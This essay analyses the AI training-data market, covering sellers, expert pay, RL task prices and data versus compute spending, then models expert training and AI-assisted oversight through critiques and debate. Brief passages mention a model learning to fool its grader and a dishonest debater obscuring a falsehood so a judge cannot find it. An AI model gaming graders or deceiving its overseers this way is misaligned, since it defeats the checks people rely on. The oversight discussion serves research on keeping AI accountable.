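*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that these buyers work in different ways. Anthropic buys RL environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, from more than a dozen firms, probably to make them compete on price. OpenAI spends more on data but uses fewer suppliers, and is building its own team to replace some of them. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams buy what they need. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes from May 2026, says that Chinese developers mostly build their own environments because they think the data on sale is poor.

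The largest sellers, such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, recruit experts and sell their work, and more than 35 smaller firms specialise in environments. Scale AI was one of the main suppliers until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and OpenAI and Google stopped buying from it because they compete with Meta. Developers also pay for existing archives and databases, which are not supervision data, in deals that *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

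The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT needed only to pass a screening test. NOTA6, in an article based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, reports that developers now hire professionals to write rubrics and ideal answers, and sometimes to explain every step of their reasoning. Some write "stumpers", requests that the newest model cannot handle. In the most elaborate projects, a team of consultants or bankers plays the staff of an invented company and produces a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts. Another team then uses these files to write tasks that the model cannot complete.

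The subjects have changed too. Mathematics and programming came first because they are easy to grade. By January 2026, the people Barber and Denain interviewed expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One thought that demand for mathematics might be shrinking.

### What experts earn

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compiles the hourly rates that data firms advertise. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. The table shows the median rates at the lowest- and highest-paying firms in each field.

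| Field | Lowest-paying firm | Highest-paying firm | Firms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Firms hire in different countries, which explains part of the pay gap. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying firm typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in the same category of work. These categories are broad, so some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the work. A "medicine" role could mean checking terminology or reviewing a diagnosis.

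PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer.

Few people earn that much. Mercor paid an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Kim's *Mercor*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary. That is still about twice the median hourly wage of $42 that GDPval used to value professionals' time.

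Kim estimates that the developer pays about 35% more than the expert receives, or $115 for work that earns the expert $85. This mark-up has probably grown since. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a report on financial documents that The Information obtained. If contractors' pay is the main cost, the price of an hour's work rose from 1.37 to 1.49 times the expert's pay. A buyer could therefore pay 9% more while experts earned the same.

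### The number of experts and the sellers' revenue

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that the company's network has more than five million paid experts. Far fewer are at work at any time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, or a little over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour.

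In October 2025, Mercor reported the same number of contractors but paid them only $1.5 million a day. If both headcounts are right, daily pay grew because contractors worked longer hours or earned more per hour. Or Mercor may have repeated an old headcount.

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) gives the better-known figure of $2 billion a year, which Foody announced in July. That figure is June's revenue multiplied by twelve. Doubling the half-year revenue gives about $1.2 billion, so the $2 billion figure depends on sales staying at June's level.

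Snorkel AI, a smaller seller, increased its annualised revenue from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026).

Estimates for other firms conflict. Kim puts Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1.2 billion, while Kourabi and Patel put its annual rate closer to $1 billion in January 2026. For Scale's 2024 revenue, Kim gives $870 million and Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion. Kim's latest figures for Mercor and five rivals, from 2024 and 2025, total about $3 billion. The estimate that developers spent more than $10 billion in 2025 must therefore either include their own data teams and many other suppliers or be too high.

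### What an RL task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. One, who had mostly seen prices in that range, said $20,000 would be rare but possible for especially complex software tasks.

The software setting for a task costs extra. A working copy of a simple website sells for about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to Kourabi and Patel. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Hundreds of tasks can share one copy, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

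Exclusive rights make a task or environment four to five times more expensive. Barber and Denain do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the seller gives up sales to other buyers. If a seller could sell the same task to five developers, selling it to only one would mean losing four sales.

Reliable prices from later in 2026 are hard to find. *The data industry is still immature* reports secondhand that Anthropic and OpenAI pay over $1 million for a single environment. Even if that is true, the price per task may not have risen, because an environment with 500 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million.

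Free alternatives also hold prices down. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 programming tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Sellers can charge these prices only for tasks that developers cannot extract from public material or have a model write for a few dollars.

### Whether cheap tasks waste computing

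In August 2025, Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, argued that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Attempts at advanced tasks were getting five times longer each year, so within a year they would average 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $7.50, and the 64 attempts in a training run would cost $480. Using the task in five runs would bring the computing cost to $2,400.

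The argument is that data and computing are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good. Suppose a developer can choose between a task that costs $100 and a better one that costs $1,000. If computing adds $2,400 to each, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, and the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 1.36 times as much from it. If computing added only $240, the totals would be $340 and $1,240, and the model would have to learn about 3.6 times as much.

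Mechanize also predicts that developers will raise their spending per task on data and computing in proportion. The calculation does not establish this, because the result depends on how much better the more expensive task is. If the model learns only a tenth more from it, the cheaper task is still better value. Developers can also limit the waste by testing tasks before using them in full. Eight attempts cost $60 and reveal many broken tasks before the developer spends the other $2,340. They are less likely to reveal a grader that the model learns to fool later in training.

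Mechanize's forecast has partly come true. Five months later, most tasks still cost less than $2,000, and no reliable later figure shows a typical price of several thousand dollars. Mechanize also expected developers to replace large numbers of low-paid contractors with full-time experts who spend months on the work. Pay has risen, but Mercor has grown by hiring experts by the hour, often for projects that last only days or weeks.

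Mechanize's estimate of the computing cost is probably too high for a developer that runs its own models, because the $15 is a retail price that includes profit. If the developer's own cost is a third of that, the five runs cost $800, and it has less reason to buy expensive tasks.

Cheaper computing weakens the case only if token prices fall faster than attempts lengthen. If attempts become five times longer each year, the price per token has to fall by more than 80% a year for a task to become cheaper to run. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, which is more than enough. But a developer training its newest model does not get the full benefit, because that model is usually larger or more capable than last year's.

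### Data costs and computing costs

Two claims about spending on human data relative to computing appear to conflict. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. Barber and Denain expect spending on RL environments to remain small compared with spending on computing.

The two claims are based on different computing costs. Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of major data-labelling firms and compared it with the cost of training six models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They counted only each model's final training run, which produced the released version, and left out earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that final runs account for only a minority of such spending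 at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Kim's 2024 revenue figures for Scale and Surge add up to about $2.1 billion. That is roughly two-fifths of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing that year, even though Scale and Surge also sold to OpenAI's competitors.

Zhu and Kang's six models also leave out some computing from 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September of that year, but the model isn't included because it came out in 2025. With figures from the middle of Epoch's ranges, training it would have cost about $400 million (70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour).

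Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. The figure looks like an average of the firms' growth rates. It cannot be the growth in total spending, because Kim puts Mercor's annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars in September 2024, when Scale was taking in hundreds of millions. Even very fast growth at Mercor would have changed the total only a little.

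One comparison of data and computing costs depends on an assumed price for the data. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 examples, using $500,000 of computing, and did not report how much it spent on labels. If people had made each example for $100, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. At $1 each, close to the price of a machine-written task, the data would have cost $140,000, less than a third as much as the computing.

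Zhu and Kang's comparison suits a developer who follows a published method and needs few experiments. Human data may well be that developer's largest cost, but it is not the largest cost at the leading companies. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million a year for training data. That is under 3% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026.

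Anthropic's plans are less clear. In 2025 it discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI cites for training Anthropic's models in 2025. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use. If it did spend $1 billion, that would be less than a quarter of that year's training costs, because its computing costs are growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

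### How spending can rise while the human-label range narrows

Developers can pay more for human labels even as fewer kinds of work need them. Total spending is

kinds of work × items judged of each kind × labels per item × price per label

Suppose a developer used to buy human labels for 100 kinds of work, with 1,000 items of each kind and one $2 label per item, for a total of $200,000. Machines then take over the labeling for 60 of those kinds. For each of the remaining 40, the developer pays experts to judge 500 items, with five labels per item at $50 per label. People now label 60% fewer kinds of work, but the developer still buys 100,000 labels, and its spending has risen to $5 million.

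The price per label can also rise without any increase in hourly pay, because better models make it harder to write a task they fail. Suppose an expert earning $85 an hour spends half an hour drafting each task. If the model solves half of the drafts, a task it fails costs $85 on average. If a better model solves 90%, the expert needs ten drafts on average, and the cost rises to $425. The average cost of a usable task is the cost of one draft divided by the share of drafts that the model fails. This formula assumes that experts don't get better at finding the model's weaknesses, though some do.

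Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of the time. A developer that keeps 10,000 tasks in use has to replace 10,000 a year if each lasts a year, but 30,000 if each lasts four months. Developers therefore buy more tasks when progress is faster, as long as people can still write suitable ones.

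Developers also want tasks for work they haven't covered yet. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that public benchmarks test at least one work task with five or more prompts in 208 of 923 occupations, including 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor would like to fill these gaps, and there may not be a paying customer for tests of every missing occupation. Still, the count shows how much professional work developers have yet to measure publicly.

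Companies that use AI may also add to demand. Each has its own rules and systems, so a bank may need graders that nobody else has written. Mercor expects to earn more revenue from AI start-ups and large companies than from model developers by 2028, and expects model developers' share to fall from 91% to under a third by 2030. Mercor was raising money when it made these forecasts, but demand from these companies could make spending grow even if the leading developers buy less.

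Revenue is also becoming a worse measure of human work. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains its main cost, they would receive about 44 cents of each dollar customers spend in 2030, down from 67 cents in 2026. Mercor's sales could therefore grow by half over that period without contractors earning more in total. At Snorkel, AI already does much of the quality control, while experts design the tasks and scoring criteria.

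### How easily buyers can find more experts

How much prices rise with demand depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage increase in hours offered for each 1% increase in pay. If the elasticity is constant at e, then buying k times as many hours multiplies pay by

k^(1/e)

Doubling the hours people work requires raising hourly pay by 19% if the elasticity of labor supply is 4, but quadrupling it if the elasticity is 0.5. Nobody has published an estimate of this elasticity for this market, so the evidence is indirect.

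Much of the evidence suggests that general professional labour is easy to find. In August 2025, Handshake reported that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications for each job had risen by 26%. NOTA6's interviewees included writers, teachers and film workers who could not find other jobs and dropped whatever they were doing when new tasks appeared. Almost all of those who had worked for Mercor said that demands grew and pay fell as a project went on, which a buyer could not keep up for long if experts were scarce. One writer moved to a similar project with harder tasks and earned $8 an hour less.

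Fewer people can do the work in narrow specialities. A project that needs condensed matter physicists cannot hire unemployed graduates from other fields, and few physicists have that training. The advertised rates of $170 and $400 an hour suggest that buyers have to outbid other employers who pay well. As machines take over the easier judgments, demand moves towards these smaller groups, where each additional hour of work demanded raises the price more. Training could eventually enlarge the groups, but not in time for a project that starts next week.

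One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the firm's revenue. An expert's work is useful only if somebody can tell it is good, and the people who can are often the ones the firm most needs to write tasks. If a task costs $600 to write and reviewers reject a quarter of submissions, each usable task costs $800, excluding the cost of review. If hurried hiring raises the rejection rate to half, that rises to $1,200 at the same hourly pay.

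Time pressure can also reduce the amount of human judgment in the data. A retail specialist told NOTA6 that the time allowed for each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At the same hourly pay, that cuts the labour cost of a task by 56%. To keep up, the specialist turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to change a prompt so that they would fail it. The specialist then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. Data firms forbid this and try to detect it, because they sell the work as human expertise.

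## How new expert judges are trained

Higher pay can draw existing experts into labelling, but training new ones takes years, and much of that training is routine work. Junior lawyers, for example, learn to judge contracts by reviewing many of them. AI can now do much of that reviewing cheaply. If juniors stop doing it, fewer people may be able to check AI's work later.

### Expertise as a stock that fades

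In the model by Catalini and colleagues, expertise settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d, where T_m and T_sim are the shares of time people spend on routine work and on practice, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. The law of motion behind this formula shows how quickly it gets there. Each year the stock of expertise, S_nm, changes by

T_m + T_sim − d · S_nm

If d is 0.1 and people spend 0.6 of their time on routine work and none on practice, the stock of expertise is 6. If machines start doing half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, the stock eventually falls to 3. The cost of a check is inversely proportional to expertise, so each check then costs twice as much at the same wage.

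The stock falls slowly, to 4.8 after five years and 4.1 after ten, when checks cost 46% more than at the start. It recovers just as slowly. If people took back all the routine work after ten years, the stock would be only about 4.85 five years later.

To keep the stock at 6, people would have to spend 30% of their time practising, which is all the time that automation freed. Catalini and colleagues also suggest a flexible rule, under which practice increases as the stock falls below a target: T_sim = d × (target − S_nm). With a target of 6, the stock settles at only 4.5, because practice would stop at 6 and the remaining routine work is not enough to keep the stock there. If the routine work is lost permanently, practice therefore has to continue even when the stock is at its target.

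The paper's fuller version adds formal education, T_e:

δ · T_e^γ · (T_m + σ · T_sim)^(1−γ) − d · S_nm

Here δ sets the overall speed of learning, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a field depends on theory. Catalini and colleagues give theoretical physics as an example of a field with a high γ and entrepreneurship as one with a low γ. Halving routine work lowers the long-run stock by 13% if γ is 0.8 and by 43% if γ is 0.2.

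The remaining term, σ, is the fidelity of practice, meaning how much an hour of practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. At a fidelity of one half, people need to spend 0.6 of their time replacing the lost routine work, instead of 0.3. After the routine work they still do, they have 0.1 left for steering and checking AI, down from 0.4. People who practice on poor simulations could therefore keep their ability to judge AI's work but have little time to use it.

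### Why firms train juniors

The law of motion takes people's time on routine work as given, but that time depends on whether firms hire beginners. *The AI Becker problem*, from Silicon Continent, draws on the economist Gary Becker's point that a firm has little reason to pay to teach skills that an employee can take to a rival. Professional firms get around this by billing clients for juniors' work while the juniors learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, but not if clients can get the same review from AI for a few dollars.

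Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model training as an exchange in which juniors, who have no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, work in return for being taught. AI makes simple work less valuable, but it may also make fully trained people more productive. The net effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

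A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces X a year, and the senior keeps everything the junior produces during training. A junior who leaves early can earn only what that junior already knows how to produce. Income a year away is worth about 10% less than income now, which makes the discount rate, r, 0.1. To keep a junior for T years, the senior has to hold back knowledge, so that the junior starts at an output of no more than X · e^(−rT) and improves gradually. In today's money, the senior earns

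T · X · e^(−rT)

Longer training gives more years of free labour, but from a less productive junior. The best length is 1/r, which is ten years when r is 10% a year, and the junior then starts at X/e, about 37% of full output X.

If AI alone produces less than X/e, even a new junior does better than AI, and the bargain doesn't change. If AI produces half of X, the senior has to start by teaching the junior enough to produce at least that much. The remaining training lasts 6.9 years, and the senior earns 6% less. If AI produces 80% of X, the remaining training lasts 2.2 years and the senior's earnings fall by about half. As AI improves relative to X, training becomes shorter and less profitable, and it stops once the earnings no longer cover the cost of hiring and teaching. A rise in X can offset the loss. With AI at half of X, a 10% increase in both X and AI's output would more than make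 up for the senior's 6% loss.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the same effects in a law firm. Associates start on more advanced work and finish their training sooner, so partners get fewer years of cheap labour from them. But AI also increases what a well-trained associate can bill.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, is more concerned with whom juniors work for. In Ide's model, juniors become exactly as skilled as the expert who employs them. An expert's project has N tasks, machines do I of them, and juniors do the rest, so each expert who takes on a project trains N − I juniors. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

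(N − I)^θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptional experts are less rare. With N at 2.7, I at 1 and θ at 0.5, each expert trains 1.7 juniors and output grows by 30% a generation. If machines take over another 0.5 of the tasks, each expert trains 1.2 juniors and growth falls to about 10%.

Every junior keeps a job in this example, but the best experts need fewer juniors, so the others go to weaker experts who previously had none. The share of experts with juniors rises from 59% to 83%, and the average quality of training falls. Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts time. If each expert could run 50% more projects, each would train 1.8 juniors, slightly more than before.

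*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI can create junior work as well as remove it. Managers use AI to develop new products and services, which give juniors new tasks to learn from. If learning on the job is important enough, the same economy can settle into either of two lasting states. In one, skilled managers create plenty of junior work, juniors become skilled managers, and cheaper AI speeds up the cycle. In the other, which the paper calls a human-capital trap, cheaper AI removes the remaining junior work until nobody learns on the job. Firms make about the same profit in both states, so they have little reason to prefer the first.

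The models differ on whether better ways for juniors to pay for their training would solve the problem. In Ide's model they would, because juniors would gladly borrow to work for the best experts. Afrouzi and colleagues think they would not be enough, because one junior who accepts lower pay cannot change how much a firm automates, and one firm that trains more people mostly benefits its competitors. They propose taxing profits from automation and subsidising the development of new work at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would discourage new work as well as automation. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) make a similar argument about law in *The training crisis*. They believe every competitor is using up a supply of trained people that the whole profession needs.

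Afrouzi and colleagues' explanation seems more relevant to the supply of judges. A company that buys expert verdicts ten years from now will depend on training that other firms pay for today, and a junior who borrowed to pay for training would not take that company's needs into account.

### Evidence on entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was about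 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. The shortfall among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the work.

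The apprenticeship models would predict these patterns, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused them. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The difference shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms.

Researchers disagree about what the figures mean. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), studies by Lodefalk and colleagues in Sweden and by Tucker in the United States also found declines among young workers in exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI became much weaker in some settings once they accounted for remote work, but the ADP result persists after a similar adjustment. Fairlie and Wu and the OECD found either no distinct fall in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment.

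Higher interest rates are another possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring, since they discourage hiring in general. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In an August update, they add that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. These arguments against the interest-rate explanation are fairly strong, but they do not establish how much of the gap comes from AI.

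Even a large fall in hiring would take a long time to reduce the number of experts. Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert, who then works for thirty. If the number of people entering the profession each year drops by 19% and stays there, the number of experts does not change for a decade. It then falls by about 0.6% of its original level each year and is about 6% lower after twenty years. This delay makes the problem hard to notice, because firms can cut junior hiring for ten years without running short of experienced staff.

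Job counts are also an imperfect measure of training. Exposed occupations include customer service as well as software development, and few customer service jobs lead to work as an expert judge. Juniors can also keep their jobs but learn less from them. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which participants who worked with AI acquired less of the skill they would need to advance. Random assignment rules out the explanation that weaker learners chose to use AI more. But the experiment did not measure how quickly experts lose a skill. Under the law of motion, a radiologist who reads half as many scans without help would eventually lose half of that expertise, unless checking the AI's readings also counts as practice.

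### Mathematicians who may leave

A profession can also lose future experts because they no longer expect a career in it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, and 69.9% said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone down over the last couple of months. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

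The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who reported a lower probability of staying may also still stay, and someone who went from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who went from 90% to 10%. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It is good evidence of widespread worry but a poor basis for predicting the future number of mathematicians.

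One respondent gave an example of the routine work that trains experts. Their first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do these easily, but the project taught the respondent a great deal and led to a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent advises continuing to give students such projects even if ChatGPT can do them. Universities can follow this advice more easily than law firms can, because universities exist partly to teach and do not have to sell the calculations to a client. But they still need money, and another respondent feared that administrators would choose $2,000 of AI use over a $40,000 postdoctoral grant.

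In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose training that relies more on mentoring, discussion and oral examinations. They would also set up research labs where people think through problems together and, as part of their training, carefully check what AI produces.

### Experts who train their replacements

The codifier's curse, in which experts' labels help machines take over the experts' own work, also appears in the fuller model by Catalini and colleagues. There, the knowledge available to machines grows partly through research and partly by

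β · T_nm

where T_nm is the time people spend steering and checking AI, and β is the share of that effort that digital systems manage to record.

This creates a collective action problem for experts who sell their labels. Suppose 100 experts have similar skills, and a developer offers each of them $10,000 for labels. Every expert who sells lowers the later earnings of all 100 by $200 each. The table shows what one expert gains or loses.

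| | The other 99 refuse | The other 99 sell |
|---|---|---|
| **This expert refuses** | $0 | −$19,800 |
| **This expert sells** | +$9,800 | −$10,000 |

Each expert is $9,800 better off selling labels, whatever the others do, so everyone sells and everyone ends up $10,000 worse off than if all had refused. An agreement to refuse would be hard to keep. If labels from ten experts are enough to train the system, the agreement fails even when 90 of the 100 honour it. An expert with unique skills is in a better position, because they bear the whole loss and can demand a price that covers it.

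The table leaves out everyone who would benefit from cheaper judgments, so what is bad for the experts may still be good overall. Patients, for example, gain if a machine learns to read scans as well as a specialist.

In Catalini and colleagues' equations, this process adds β · T_nm to recorded knowledge and subtracts nothing from expertise, S_nm, although they write that it hollows expertise out. A lawyer who has labelled 1,000 contracts can judge the next one at least as well as before, but the price of the part of the lawyer's skill that a machine can now reproduce falls immediately.

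A lower price for expert judgment can later reduce the supply of experts. Fewer people will spend ten years learning a skill that pays less, and those who have it get less practice once machines do the work. In the training bargain Garicano and Rayo describe, expert labels raise what AI can produce alone. This shortens training unless the labels raise trained people's output by at least as much. The effect on supply is weaker where experts keep meeting new kinds of cases, because skill in handling them remains scarce and may even become more expensive.

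### Learning by checking and by simulation

All of these losses could be smaller if people learn from judging AI's work, a possibility the law of motion leaves out. Suppose that an hour of checking teaches half as much as an hour of routine work. In the earlier example, people spend 0.6 of their time on routine work and 0.4 on checking, so the stock is (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.1, or 8. If half the routine work goes to machines and people use the time for more checking, the stock becomes (0.3 + 0.35) / 0.1, or 6.5, a fall of 19% instead of half. If checking teaches as much as routine work, the stock does not fall.

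People probably learn more from checking work when they find out that they were wrong. A reviewer who learns that an approved contract later caused a dispute can correct the mistake, while a labeller who never hears about a verdict again may only repeat old habits. Data firms could give experts feedback by showing them how colleagues judged the same item, but this might make their later verdicts less independent.

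Paid labelling is also mostly open to people who are already experts, such as the professionals who graded GDPval. It may keep them in practice, but it does little to train someone who has never had the job.

Beginners would gain more from simulated practice. A trainee could review fifty contracts in a month, each with a planted error, and see the right answer immediately after each attempt. The same errors might take several years to turn up in an ordinary job. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create personalised exercises that "far exceed the efficiency" of learning on the job. Their equation does not allow for this, since it caps the fidelity of practice at 1, the value of real work. If an hour of practice taught twice as much as an hour of real work, people could replace the lost 0.3 of routine work with 0.15 of practice. The paper offers no measurements, so it is unknown how much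 practice time could be saved.

AI can also make practice worse. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a tutor that students rate highly because it hands them the answers, so they skip the effort that would have taught them. A model that prevents learning when used as an assistant could build skill if it set problems and withheld the answers.

They also think simulation has a limit. A machine can learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly, so simulated practice can bring people up to the frontier of knowledge but not beyond it. This matters less for training than it may seem, because the routine work that has always trained juniors is also work that machines can now do, and it was valuable because it prepared people for harder work.

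Someone still has to pay for training by simulation, because a junior reviewing a simulated contract doesn't earn money for the firm as one reviewing a real contract does. Kellogg Insight mentions several possible solutions: government grants and loans, agreements to work for lower pay after training, and better university preparation so that graduates start out more capable than AI. Cheap simulations would help most with university preparation, because students already expect to spend time on exercises that earn no money.

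Faster training is especially valuable when the lower limit, the difficulty below which buyers prefer machine labels, is rising. Suppose a trainee can judge work at difficulty 2, and the lower limit is 4 and rises by 0.6 a year. A trainee who improves by 0.8 a year closes the gap by 0.2 a year and reaches the limit after ten years. If better practice doubles the trainee's rate of improvement to 1.6 a year, reaching the limit takes two years. If the limit rises by 0.8 a year or more, a trainee who improves at the original rate never reaches it.

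## How AI assistance extends human judgment

Training new judges takes years, but AI assistance can quickly make existing judges more accurate or faster. Accuracy usually matters more because it determines how many opinions a buyer has to pool. If assistance raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%, a reliable verdict takes 17 votes instead of about 65. The verdict then costs about half as much, even if each assisted judgment takes twice as long.

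### Critiques of an answer

The simplest form of assisted oversight is a critique. A model lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. A lawyer might need an hour to read a contract closely, but only a few minutes to confirm that clause 4 contradicts clause 19.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that a model's critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

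*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines when a critic is useful, with AI models as the judges. On coding and logic tasks, critics helped in three of five pairings of models. They helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic took part, and the critic didn't help. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate with less computation.

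Critiques save the most time when people look only at work in which a model has flagged a fault, as the annotators did for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI critiques. But then nobody finds the errors the model missed. If the model flags 70% of errors and people confirm 90% of those, they find 63% of the errors. Even if they confirmed every flagged error, they would find only 70%. Experts still have to examine some unflagged work in full to learn what the model misses.

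### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 for questions that people cannot answer unaided. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points in dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge might have to read. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out every step of a computation. The other debater either accepts it or points to one step as wrong. The judge reads which step this is and checks its claimed result against its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most

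log₂(s) + 3

bits of information. That is 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. The judge's work hardly grows with the size of the project, because the debaters do the searching.

The calculation assumes that an honest debater can find any error and that the judge always rules correctly on a single step. A judge who misjudges one disputed step in ten gets one disputed case in ten wrong. A dishonest debater might also spread a falsehood over so many plausible steps that an honest one cannot find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for this problem. The protocol repeatedly splits an argument into smaller steps and still needs few human judgments, though the result is so far theoretical.

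### Ruling on one alleged error

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, apply a similar idea to testing models. They describe four conditions under which human testing breaks down:

- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- They cannot verify a proposed reference answer.
- They cannot assess a whole answer.
- They cannot tell a difficult question from an ambiguous one.

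Under any of these conditions, people may still be able to judge a specific allegation. Confirming that a 50-page proof is valid may be impossible, while checking a counterexample to one of its lemmas takes a few minutes. The protocol therefore has models write the questions, answer them and look for errors:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. A second model may object that the question is flawed or the answer is wrong, and a successful objection removes the question. This discourages questions that nobody can answer.
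2. The second model answers the question. If it gives up, the questioner wins.
3. The questioner accepts the answer or alleges a specific error and supplies evidence. It may also allege that missing steps make the answer impossible to check.
4. The two models argue about the allegation for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, people rule on that allegation alone.

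An answer counts as correct if no allegation against it succeeds. The scoring model then estimates the strength of each answerer and the difficulty of each question from the results:

chance that an answer survives = σ(strength − difficulty)

The function σ is the one used to train reward models. Nobody has to say in advance how hard a question is.

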